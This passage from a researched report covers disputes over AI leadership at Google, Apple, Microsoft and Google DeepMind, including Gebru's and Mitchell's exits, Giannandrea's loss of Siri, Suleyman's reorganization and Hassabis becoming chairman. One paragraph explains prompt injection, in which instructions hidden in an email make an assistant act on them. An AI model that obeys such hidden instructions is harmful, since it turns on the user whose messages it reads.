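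Dean later told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. Vice reported that the paper went into internal review on 7 October and was approved the next day, and that other staff disputed the two-week rule. In both accounts somebody at Google approved the paper, but Dean objected that the approval came too soon.

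In November Kacholia ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues by the 27th, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed flaws, which he could read aloud to Gebru but not send her. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the document contained no specific edits and included a complaint that the paper was too bleak. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper.

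Dean was more specific in an email to staff, reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, where he wrote that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. A company can reasonably refuse to put its name to work it considers out of date. But authors usually fix missing citations by adding them, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

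Simonite could not establish who had wanted to stop the paper, or why. One employee told him that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf battle with Google's other responsible-AI teams, which worked more closely with its product groups.

### Resignation or dismissal

On 1 December Gebru wrote to Kacholia, offering to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave once she'd had time to prepare her team. The same day she wrote to an internal list for women at Google Brain, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference.

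Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day and wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". Her reason was the message to the women's list, parts of which she called inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager, according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*.

"Dismissal" describes Gebru's departure better than "resignation", because Google decided when she would leave. Google is right that she had said she would leave if it refused her terms, and she might have left a few weeks later anyway. But she had asked to negotiate a last date after her vacation, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported, and Google made her leave that night because of a different email.

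Google had some grounds for acting quickly. It told Simonite that managers had withheld details of the feedback because they feared Gebru would spread it inside the company. She had also just criticized her superiors to a large group of colleagues. One unnamed Google researcher called her behavior "very far outside the norm". But some people who thought she had behaved badly also considered the company's response clumsy.

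### Mitchell's dismissal and the new center

Mitchell kept leading the team and criticized Google publicly. According to Simonite's sources inside the company, she wrote a script to retrieve notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google cut off her network access in January and fired her on 19 February. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google said a review had confirmed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

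Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. She could have broken the rules, and management could also have been glad to lose her. To judge between the two explanations, an outsider would need to know how Google treated other employees who copied similar files, but Google did not include that information in its statement.

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google announced that Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, would lead a new center for responsible AI. According to Telecompaper's *Google appoints head of new centre on responsible AI* (2021), she would oversee ten teams, including the scientists who studied AI ethics, and report to Dean. Google's own announcement, Hejazi Moghadam's *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google* (2021), presented the appointment as a new project for an accomplished engineer and, as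 VentureBeat pointed out, mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell. One member of the ethics team complained of being among "the last to know about a massive reorganisation", according to Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*.

Croak sat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, the internal body that Google later chose to oversee DeepMind's research. She had asked Gebru for a copy of the paper before the dispute began, and she told staff that she respected Gebru and that what had happened to her was unfortunate, so she was not an obvious opponent of the team's work. But the reorganization put the team under Croak, who reported to Dean, and by the next day neither of the team's co-leaders still worked at Google.

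### How it became public without a board

Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. Dean emailed his version of events to staff on 3 December and later posted it online himself. Within days, Platformer published his email together with Gebru's message to the women's list. Dean wrote that Gebru had told hundreds of people to stop work on important diversity programs. He summarized that part of her message fairly but left out her alternative, which was to hold leaders accountable and look for pressure from outside the company.

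Google employees and outside supporters petitioned the company's executives to explain the decision in full. More than 1,400 people signed the petition within two days, nearly 600 of them Google employees, according to Fortune (2020). In total, 2,695 Google employees and 4,302 outside supporters from universities, industry and civil society later signed it.

On 16 December the rest of the Ethical AI team wrote to Sundar Pichai, asking him to bring Gebru back at a higher level and remove Kacholia from their reporting line. They also wanted Kacholia and Dean to apologize to Gebru, Engadget reported. The same day, nine members of Congress, led by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden, published a letter asking Pichai about his plans to review Gebru's exit and about Google's rules for publishing research, according to The Business Standard's *Google staff demand exec step aside after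 ethicist's firing*.

Leaks kept the conflict in the news. In December, Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for research on "sensitive topics" (carried by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, 2020). Mitchell, who still worked there, warned in that article of "a serious problem of censorship" if Google blocked papers for reasons other than their quality. Another researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained in an internal email that company lawyers had changed a paper on language models to play down its findings and remove references to Google's technology. Reuters obtained details of that email and a recording of a staff meeting.

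Some employees left. David Baker, an engineering director who had worked at Google for 16 years, said publicly that he was quitting over its treatment of Gebru. Bengio resigned in April 2021 and went to Apple. Fortune (2021) reported that his farewell email did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute, so his reasons are less certain than Baker's. But Gebru and Mitchell had considered him an ally, and the team accused Kacholia of bypassing him to fire Gebru.

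The DeepMind talks, still going on that winter, show that having a parent company does not determine how public a conflict becomes. DeepMind's founders still hoped for a deal, while Gebru had already lost her job and had a large following among researchers and journalists. Google's staff also had experience organizing. About 20,000 had walked out in 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and others had campaigned against a Pentagon contract.

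### What Google conceded

Pichai apologized in a memo to all staff on 9 December. He wrote that Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" and led some people to question their place at Google, and he promised to review what had happened. He did not call her exit a firing or a resignation, according to CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar*. Gizmodo noted that he also never suggested that parting with her had been a mistake. Gebru rejected the apology.

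The review ended on 19 February, the day Google fired Mitchell. Dean told staff that the company should have handled the situation with more sensitivity and that he was sorry. In a memo obtained by Axios (*Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry*, 2021), he announced that Google would tie the pay of executives at vice president level and above partly to diversity goals, streamline its process for publishing research, and introduce new procedures for sensitive exits. KTVZ reported that human resources staff would review those exits and that Google would more than double the number of people working on employee retention.

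The pay rule partly addressed Gebru's complaint that leaders faced no consequences for failing to hire and promote women and Black employees. The exit procedure might stop a manager from ending someone's employment by email overnight, but the people reviewing the decision would still work for Google.

Research executives explained the new publication rules at the staff meeting whose recording Reuters heard. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reported that Google was testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and help scientists through the review, and planned to introduce it by the end of June. Most papers would not need extra vetting.

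Researchers would therefore learn earlier than Gebru had what the company might object to. But a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. A paper like hers would probably have faced more reviewers under the new rules, including people whose products it criticized.

Google may also have met the team's demand about Kacholia. Because Croak reported directly to Dean, the reorganization seems to have taken Kacholia out of the team's reporting line. Google did not present the reorganization as a response to the letter.

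### What it did not concede

Google did not reinstate Gebru or accept that it had fired her. It kept the findings of its review private, so the petition's signers never got the full explanation they had asked for. It also did not tell Gebru who had objected to her paper. After the February changes, she complained that nobody had been held accountable, according to Android Central's *Google fires another AI Ethics lead while promising to do better* (2021). Dean kept his post and oversaw the new center.

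The company also failed to suppress the paper, which came out in 2021. Google largely got its employees' names off it, but made it famous in the process. The author list in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* has only four names, and three of the Google team's members are missing. Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

### Whose decision it was

Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the final decision on the paper. Kacholia then sent the email that ended Gebru's employment, although Gebru blamed Dean. There is no public sign that Alphabet's board took part or that the two executives needed Pichai's approval. Pichai could have overruled them afterwards, but he left their decision in place and apologized for its effects.

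Gebru's threat to leave gave her leverage only if Google wanted to keep her. She lost that leverage when Kacholia accepted her departure, before the public support came. The petition had more than three times as many employee signatures as the letter that helped bring Altman back to OpenAI, but its signers asked for an explanation and did not threaten to resign. They were also a small minority of Google's more than 100,000 employees, while nearly everyone at OpenAI had signed the letter. Google said it had hundreds of other people working on responsible AI, so it could do without the leaders of a small team.

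The publicity did Google some harm. A conference on fairness in technology dropped the company as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, an academic who studies AI's social effects, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. Dean admitted in May 2021 that Google had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. That month Google also announced that large language models would play a bigger part in its search engine and voice assistant.

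## Apple and Microsoft, 2025 and 2026: AI chiefs lose duties first

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell left Google abruptly, and both criticized the company in public. A chief executive who is unhappy with a more senior AI leader can act more quietly by giving the leader's teams to other executives without changing the leader's title. Tim Cook of Apple did this to his head of AI, John Giannandrea, in the spring of 2025, and Apple announced Giannandrea's retirement that December. Satya Nadella of Microsoft took the Copilot assistant away from Mustafa Suleyman in March 2026, though this was less clearly a demotion.

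### Giannandrea's job at Apple

Apple hired Giannandrea from Google in 2018 to bring its scattered AI work, including research, testing and the voice assistant Siri, into one group. He reported directly to Cook. Three executives had already overseen Siri since 2011. The last, software chief Craig Federighi, told his staff that Giannandrea was "exactly the kind of person we needed for AI", according to *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI*, a May 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek feature that relies mostly on unnamed employees.

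Giannandrea soon wanted to spend much more on AI than some of his colleagues did. Several of them told Bloomberg Businessweek that Federighi resisted large investments because he did not see AI as a core feature of phones and computers. In 2023 Giannandrea asked for more of the chips that train AI models. Apple had about 50,000, most of them more than five years old. Cook approved doubling the chip budget, but the finance chief, Luca Maestri, cut the increase, according to a New York Times report summarized in Laptop Mag's *Inside Apple's AI struggles*.

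Giannandrea also lost an argument about which outside chatbot to connect to Siri. He wanted Google's Gemini and told colleagues that OpenAI was not trustworthy or protective of personal data. Apple's corporate development team disagreed, and Apple chose ChatGPT. Apple later signed a multiyear agreement with Google to use Gemini models as well, according to Observer's *The 5 Apple Executives Helping Steer Tim Cook’s A.I. Vision* (2026), but by then Giannandrea was leaving.

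His biggest problem was the new Siri. In June 2024 Apple showed videos of an assistant that could answer questions from a user's emails and messages, then advertised these features for months to sell the iPhone 16. The videos came from an early prototype. Weeks before the planned release, Federighi tried the software on his own phone and was shocked that many of the features did not work. On 7 March 2025 Apple admitted that they would take "longer than we thought", in a statement printed in Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025). Apple did not announce any change of leadership.

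### Siri and robotics go to other executives

Bloomberg reported on 20 March 2025 that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to develop products and was giving Siri to Mike Rockwell, who had led Apple's Vision Pro headset project. Rockwell would report to Federighi. Apple told employees only after the report appeared, and a spokeswoman declined to comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Shuffles AI Executive Ranks in Bid to Turn Around Siri*, which carries Bloomberg's text.

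MacRumors' *NYT* (2025), another summary of the New York Times report, credits the change to Federighi, not Cook. Federighi may well have drawn up the new structure, but he and Giannandrea both reported to Cook, so he could hardly have taken Siri from Giannandrea without Cook's agreement.

Apple had been preparing the transfer for months. In 2024 it asked Kim Vorrath, one of Rockwell's deputies, to advise the Siri team, and in January 2025 it made her a senior member of Giannandrea's group. Another of Rockwell's managers started moving to the group in March. Rockwell therefore had two people he trusted inside the group before he took over Siri. Giannandrea may not have seen this as hostile, since he had long considered Rockwell a potential successor.

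In late April, Gurman (2025) reported in *Apple to strip secret robotics unit from AI chief* that Apple would also move its robotics team to John Ternus, the head of hardware engineering. Apple again declined to comment. Gurman called the move "another demotion of sorts" and wrote that Giannandrea had already lost hundreds of engineers that year. But people who knew about the plan told Gurman it would give Giannandrea's group more time to work on the underlying AI models, which Siri and other products needed.

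According to Bloomberg, Giannandrea kept his post partly because an abrupt exit would have been a public sign of turmoil in Apple's AI work.

### The retirement announcement

Apple did not publicly announce a change to Giannandrea's job until 1 December 2025. Apple (2025) said then that he was stepping down and would be an adviser until he retired in the spring. Cook thanked him for building the company's AI work. The press release credited Federighi with overseeing the new Siri, without mentioning that Giannandrea had once been in charge of it. Three executives divided up what he had left:

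- Amar Subramanya, whom Apple had just hired from Microsoft, got the foundation models (the large models behind Apple's AI features), machine learning research, and "AI Safety and Evaluation". He reports to Federighi.
- Sabih Khan, the chief operating officer, took over AI data operations and the manufacture of AI servers, according to Observer.
- Eddy Cue, the head of services, got teams whose work was close to his own, according to Lautier, in *John Giannandrea quitte officiellement Apple cette semaine*.

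Apple announced the first appointment in detail. About the other two, it said only that the rest of the organization would go to Khan and Cue, so the account of how the work was divided between them comes from press reports.

Giannandrea was a senior vice president who reported to Cook, and nobody inherited that rank. Subramanya is a vice president, one level further down. The people who test the safety of Apple's AI now report, through Subramanya, to the executive responsible for releasing Apple's software.

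Giannandrea stayed on the payroll until mid-April 2026, when his last stock grant was due to vest, according to MacRumors' *Apple's AI Chief John Giannandrea Departs This Week* (2026). The grant gave him an ordinary financial reason to stay on good terms with Apple. The company had quietly removed his name from its leadership page in December and published nothing when he left, Lautier wrote. Two weeks after leaving, he was reportedly planning to work part-time for CuspAI, a British materials startup, according to MacTech's *Apple’s former AI chief John Giannandrea is joining a science AI startup* (2026). "Retirement" was therefore a loose description of his departure, though he did not go to a direct competitor.

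### Why Giannandrea probably did not choose to go

The order of events suggests that Apple pushed Giannandrea out. He lost responsibility for Siri more than eight months before the retirement announcement, and Subramanya was already at Apple by then. The idea that the earlier changes would let him concentrate on models also looks weak, because Apple then gave the models to someone else.

Most of the detail about Cook's loss of confidence comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. But the Times report and Apple's announcement confirm the more important point, that other executives took over the AI chief's teams.

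Whether he deserved it is less clear. Some colleagues said his group lacked urgency and missed deadlines, and that he should have fought harder for money. But Siri had serious engineering problems before he arrived, and Federighi, the executive who gained most from his fall, had been reluctant to pay for AI. Mark Gurman, the Bloomberg reporter who broke much of the story, thinks a few longtime insiders run Apple like a family business and that outsiders are "not empowered enough to drive real change", as MacRumors quoted him.

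Apple's AI work continued to cause friction after Giannandrea left. In April 2026, Apple announced that Ternus, who had taken over the robotics team, would succeed Cook as chief executive. In November, *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* (Levytam, 2026) reported that Ternus had pressed Federighi in a private meeting for a more ambitious AI plan and that Rockwell was considering his future. If the report is accurate, Federighi and Rockwell, who took over Siri, now face a milder version of Giannandrea's problem.

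### Suleyman brings a team to Microsoft

Suleyman, who had helped seek an independent board for DeepMind while he worked there, later co-founded Inflection, a startup that made the chatbot Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and much of Inflection's staff. Microsoft did not buy the company, though some press accounts call the deal an acquisition. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a license to use its models. Four months earlier Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff as a group, and with Inflection it showed it could carry out such a plan.

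Nadella (2024), in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, told employees that Suleyman would be chief executive of a new organization, Microsoft AI, and report directly to Nadella. Simonyan became its chief scientist. Suleyman also took over the teams for the consumer version of Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, and a group working on generative AI.

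Suleyman never ran all of Microsoft's AI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, remained responsible for overall AI strategy and partnerships, including the most important one, with OpenAI. Rajesh Jha kept Copilot for Microsoft 365, the paid version built into Word, Excel and other office software. Suleyman ran the Copilot for ordinary users, which competed with ChatGPT.

In November 2025 Suleyman announced a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and said he would lead it. Microsoft had renegotiated its contract with OpenAI the month before. The old contract restricted Microsoft's own work on AI at or beyond human level. According to Exame's *Microsoft reposiciona liderança em IA com carta branca para desenvolver a 'superinteligência'* (2026), the new one made his focus on superintelligence possible.

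### Copilot goes to Suleyman's deputy

On 17 March 2026 Microsoft merged the consumer and business versions of Copilot under Jacob Andreou, who had led product and growth at Microsoft AI. Andreou would report to Nadella. Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna took charge of the Microsoft 365 apps and the software platform underneath Copilot. Suleyman kept his title and still reported to Nadella, but his job was now to build models.

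Unlike Apple, Microsoft published the explanation it gave its staff. *Announcing Copilot leadership update* contains memos by Nadella and Suleyman, which mostly agree. Nadella wrote that he and Suleyman had been working toward the plan "for some time". Suleyman wrote that the change would let him focus "all my energy" on superintelligence, and that Microsoft had settled its long-term plan for the computing power he needed.

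Nadella's and Suleyman's accounts differ slightly on how much of Copilot Suleyman kept. Suleyman told his staff that Andreou would have a "dotted line" to him, a secondary reporting relationship that usually carries no power to give orders. He also said he would stay involved in much of Microsoft AI's daily work. Nadella mentioned neither, but he put Suleyman on the five-person team that coordinates Copilot. Microsoft edited Suleyman's memo slightly before publishing it, so his staff may have read a somewhat different version.

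### Demotion or focus

The best evidence for a demotion is that Suleyman's product was doing badly. The Copilot app had just over 6 million daily users in February 2026, compared with 82 million for Gemini and 440 million for ChatGPT, according to Sensor Tower figures in The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. GeekWire described the reorganization as "narrowing the role" of Suleyman. Capacity wrote that Microsoft had taken both the consumer app and the office version away from him, but the 2024 memo had left the office version with Jha.

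Only about 3% of Microsoft 365's business subscribers were paying for Copilot. *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption* (Law, 2026) puts this figure at the center of the reorganization. Low adoption was a good reason for Nadella to reorganize, and so was the confusion caused by more than a dozen different Copilots (Fortune, 2026). But the figure is weak evidence that Nadella blamed Suleyman, because Suleyman had not been in charge of selling Copilot to businesses.

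Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) supports the other reading. It said that the change would free Suleyman to build new models. He kept direct access to the chief executive, and his deputy took over Copilot, whereas Apple's new head of Siri came from another division and had criticized Siri for years. In early April, soon after the change, Microsoft presented a speech-recognition model from Suleyman's group that covered 25 languages. He said it ran at about half the chip cost of leading competitors.

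Exame reported, without naming a source, that Microsoft had prepared the change for about nine months. The long preparation is weak evidence about whether Nadella imposed the change, because Apple also spent months preparing to take Siri from Giannandrea. Whether Suleyman helped plan the change matters more. According to both memos he did, and that may be true, but he and Nadella would have had good reason to present it as a joint plan even if Nadella had imposed it.

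Which of the two readings is right also depends on how much Microsoft values its own models. The Decoder noted that Nadella had once called AI models a commodity. If Microsoft still believed this, moving from the main product to the models would be a step down. But by March 2026 he was calling models "foundational to everything we build above it". Microsoft also had reason to want its own models, since cheaper ones would reduce the cost of running its products.

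Suleyman lost authority over products and gained time and computing power for research. Nadella had hired him mainly to run Copilot and other consumer products, so he lost the main part of his original job, even if he wanted the change. But there are no reports that the two men quarreled or that Nadella refused him a request, and the evidence that he was demoted is much weaker than in Apple's case.

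Giannandrea's experience is a reason for caution, because "more time for models" was also the charitable explanation for his loss of duties in April 2025. Suleyman, however, kept control of the models in the next known changes at Microsoft. When Roslansky announced in the autumn of 2026 that he was leaving, the company moved two executives under Lamanna and one under Andreou, according to Millward (2026) in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*. This gave more responsibility to the people who had taken over Copilot.

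### No sign of a dispute over safety

No source shows that either man lost duties because he wanted stricter safety limits. At Apple, the arguments were about money, deadlines and whether the software worked. Robby Walker, who ran Siri under Giannandrea, told staff that Apple had delayed the new features because they worked only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Willison (2025).

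Willison, an independent software developer, had suspected that security was also a factor. An assistant that reads private messages and can act on them is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in, say, an email and the assistant follows them. This is a real danger for the Siri that Apple had promised. But Willison called his suspicion a hunch, and even if he was right, it would not mean that Giannandrea and Cook disagreed about security.

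Giannandrea's caution about AI was mainly doubt about its usefulness. He distrusted generative AI, thought that AI agents were many years from replacing people, and told colleagues that customers did not want tools like ChatGPT. His objection to OpenAI's handling of personal data comes closer to a safety concern, but it was an argument for a different supplier, and nobody has linked it to his loss of Siri. On this evidence, he did not lose his job over concerns about safety.

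Suleyman has a stronger claim to be one. When he announced the superintelligence team, he called its goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that serves people and stays under human control. He has also argued against building AI that imitates consciousness by seeming to have emotions, desires and a sense of self.

Suleyman's position on safety won him some public support from Nadella, who wrote that Suleyman would keep "human control, agency, and economic opportunity" at the center of the work. Suleyman also got computing power and the authority to decide how his team built its models, but Microsoft had commercial reasons to grant both, so it is hard to credit them to his views on safety. Neither memo includes a binding limit, such as a test that a model must pass before release, an outside committee or a right for Suleyman to stop a product. The memos' goals are better models, lower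 costs and products that businesses will buy.

The March change may have made it harder for Suleyman to act on one of his main concerns, that people will mistake AI for a conscious being. They are most likely to do so when they talk to it every day, and Andreou now decides how the consumer Copilot looks and behaves. Suleyman can train his own models not to claim feelings, but Copilot also relies heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Andreou wanted a more humanlike assistant, Suleyman could object in the leadership team or appeal to Nadella, who would have the final say.

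## Google DeepMind, August 2026: the chief executive becomes chairman

On 5 August 2026, Google announced that Demis Hassabis would stop being chief executive of Google DeepMind and become its chairman, handing over the models and products he ran. The same day, it announced that Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, was leaving with three colleagues to start a company. Hassabis gave up more than Mustafa Suleyman, his DeepMind co-founder, who lost control of Copilot at Microsoft in March but kept control of the company's models.

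Google DeepMind was also in a long dispute with some of its researchers over military contracts. Nobody has produced evidence that this dispute led to Hassabis's move.

### The new jobs

Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's first chief scientist, and he still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that he would work on the effects of AGI on society and have few direct reports, according to the Reuters text carried by The Indian Express.

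Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Sundar Pichai. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the lab. Kavukcuoglu has worked at DeepMind for 13 years and now oversees the Gemini models, the Gemini app and the lab's frontier AI research.

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google published the memos that Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff. Both memos present the change as a chance for Hassabis to concentrate on AGI. Pichai wrote that they had long discussed such a role and that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on engagements outside the company. Hassabis described the decision as his own. He added that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while". So by his account, others were already running Gemini before August.

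Kavukcuoglu also sent staff a memo, which Google left out of its post but Axios quoted in part. He wrote that the lab's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and that the lab had to work with "absolute intention and velocity" to deliver its plans for Gemini. The two published memos and the quoted part of his do not cover who may delay a model on safety grounds.

The memos also leave unclear what the chairman of Google DeepMind does. A chairman normally leads a board, but Google DeepMind is an AI division, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned it having a board. The legal company, DeepMind Technologies, has one, but the memos contain no plan for Hassabis to join it. Based on the published evidence, he can advise Kavukcuoglu but not overrule him.

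Kavukcuoglu's combination of jobs probably matters more than the missing chief executive title, which some employees saw as a loss of status for the lab, according to Axios. In June 2025 Pichai made him Google's chief AI architect, a new post, and a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He moved from London to California but remained the lab's chief technology officer under Hassabis. For nearly 14 months he therefore reported both to Hassabis and to Hassabis's own boss, Pichai.

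Since August he has reported only to Pichai, and he has kept the architect's post. He now directs the lab's research and is also responsible for getting its models into Google's products. When those goals conflict, he can choose between them without another executive arguing the lab's side.

### Whether Google pushed Hassabis out

*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor report, gives the account most favorable to Hassabis. Two people familiar with his thinking said that nobody had forced him out and that the change had been at least a year in the making. He had been handing Kavukcuoglu the work on Gemini and consumer AI because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Albergotti interviewed Hassabis in June and found him uninterested in talking about Google's products.

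People who know what Hassabis thinks are probably close to him, so they have a reason to describe the move in a way that spares him embarrassment. But they are more likely to know his motives than most of his staff are.

*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, reports a less flattering account from several engineers. The engineer who said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis also thought the trouble with Gemini might have sped this up. Two others agreed that power was moving from London to California. One of them called the August change a "small step" in a gradual trend and said many people were upset about losing some of their separation from Alphabet.

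Google disputed this. A spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep its own leadership and its autonomy in research. All of that can be true while the lab loses influence over what it builds, because decisions about products can move elsewhere even if the researchers and senior managers stay.

The two accounts agree on much of what happened. Kavukcuoglu's promotion in June 2025 fits both the gradual handover that Albergotti's sources describe and the engineer's claim about reporting lines. One of Nolan's engineers had never seen Hassabis walk around the office where people work on Gemini, and a former employee described him as "known but not seen". Google replied that he was often in the London office and covered the working hours of both sites. The engineers' complaint supports the idea that he had lost interest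 in the job, although he may have stayed away because others were already in charge.

Who started the handover is still disputed. Engineers can see who reports to whom, but they would not normally know what Pichai and Hassabis said to each other in private.

Pichai had good reason to want a change even if Hassabis wanted one too. Google had unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model when Hassabis changed jobs. Three engineers told Nolan that Google had put too little effort into coding, which had become one of the most important uses of AI. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding but did not attribute the change of leadership to the delay.

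According to The Indian Express, Reuters reported in 2025 that some people who had worked with Hassabis thought he often put science ahead of making money for Google, though his allies rejected this. After the August announcement, a single source with direct knowledge told Reuters that senior leaders in Google Cloud, which sells the company's AI to businesses, had welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment and expected him to make Gemini more product-oriented. Their approval doesn't show that they asked for Hassabis's removal.

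John Giannandrea lost duties at Apple before he retired, which was good evidence that the company had pushed him out. Hassabis's duties also moved before his title changed, and his successor was already in place. But Bloomberg's sources said that Tim Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea, and nobody has reported anything similar about Pichai and Hassabis. Hassabis also received a post covering all of Alphabet and continued to run his own company, in a field he cares about.

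The most likely explanation is that Hassabis wanted fewer of the chief executive's duties and Google was content to let him give them up. If so, this was hardly a leadership conflict, at least by August. There may have been an earlier argument about how much of Gemini he should control, but the only evidence is one engineer's remark.

Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 5.5% on the day of the news, according to *Seismic shift at Google*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, and closed about 4% down. Some of the fall was probably a reaction to Dean's exit, since investors learned of it and Hassabis's move on the same afternoon. The disclosure rules probably did not require Alphabet to report Hassabis's move, but it could hardly have hidden a change involving a Nobel laureate who was the public face of its AI.

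### Jeff Dean leaves with Google's backing

Dean had spent 27 years at Google. He co-founded Google Brain in 2011, and in 2020 he defended the decision to block Timnit Gebru's paper. His new company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation that aims to automate machine learning research and use the results to improve its own technology. Sanjay Ghemawat, who built much of Google's early infrastructure with Dean, left to join it, as did two leading AI researchers, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le.

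Pichai thanked Dean and Ghemawat warmly in his memo, but both sides had a financial interest in staying on good terms. Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply it with computing power it needs.

Dean came closest to criticizing Google in an interview with The New York Times. He said the new company might make decisions that were "not necessarily" in its purest financial interests, Axios reported. He was talking about the freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, which a public company's shareholders might not want to fund. There is no sign that he had asked Google for stricter safety rules and failed to get them.

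A Google spokesperson told Axios that Dean's exit and Hassabis's new role were not connected. Alphabet gave Reuters no explanation for the timing. Google may have preferred to announce all its bad news at once, or wanted to settle who ran Gemini before the departures became public.

Dean, Vinyals and Noam Shazeer had led the development of Gemini together. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June, and all three were gone by early August. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic the same week as Shazeer. Employees told Nolan that the reasons for the departures included large offers from rivals, frustration at being behind, and the chance to own shares in labs about to go public.

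Dean could leave much more easily than DeepMind's founders, who had wanted to take their whole lab out of Google. According to Albergotti, Dean took three people with him and was not in charge of a major division. Google could let them go without giving up control of anything it owned.

### Hassabis's influence since August

Hassabis, a safety-minded leader, had once sought an independent board but came to think that trust and a say in decisions protect safety better. His new job is a hard test of that view. He wrote in a memo that he will keep working closely with Pichai on strategy and AGI, but he no longer runs the teams that build the models. As an adviser, he will hear about problems only if the people in charge tell him.

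The best later evidence comes from an interview that Hassabis's successor, Kavukcuoglu, gave the Financial Times in late November. Morris's *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an Arabic version of the interview, quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that he still worked very closely with Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu also acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from research on the most advanced language models, which are at the center of most current arguments about when a lab should release a product.

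A successor is unlikely to tell a newspaper that the founder has been sidelined, so the first remark deserves less weight than the second. There are no public reports of Hassabis delaying or changing a model since August, but that isn't strong evidence that he has lost his influence, because successful private advice is rarely reported.

The new job could also suit a leader who thinks binding rules should come from outside the company. Hassabis has more time to argue for a standards body covering every lab, and he does so as a senior Alphabet executive. If Alphabet opposed a rule he supported, however, he could no longer threaten to slow Gemini down.

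Google's models recovered in the meantime. After Kavukcuoglu took over, Google released four new versions of Gemini, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, which helped it compete with OpenAI and Anthropic again, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Kavukcuoglu's own account gives the reorganization only part of the credit. He told the Financial Times that the lab had chosen the right investments six or seven months earlier, which would have been in April or May, while Hassabis was still chief executive.

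Kavukcuoglu also helps to settle disputes over Google's scarce AI chips, Morris reported. At OpenAI, Jan Leike's team could not do its work because management refused it chips. A safety team at Google DeepMind that wanted more chips would now have to persuade, among others, Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for delivering Gemini. He may grant such requests, and Hassabis also had to deliver Gemini. But Hassabis did not hold the post of architect, which involves turning the lab's research into products across Google.

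### The Pentagon deal

The dispute over military work began long before the change of leadership. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that nobody would use the lab's technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. In 2018, after protests over the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons.

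The first promise did not stop Google from selling cloud services to armed forces, and those services reportedly included AI developed by DeepMind. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter against such contracts. They asked Google to cut off military users and create an internal body to prevent future military use. Four unnamed employees later said the company had not given them a meaningful answer.

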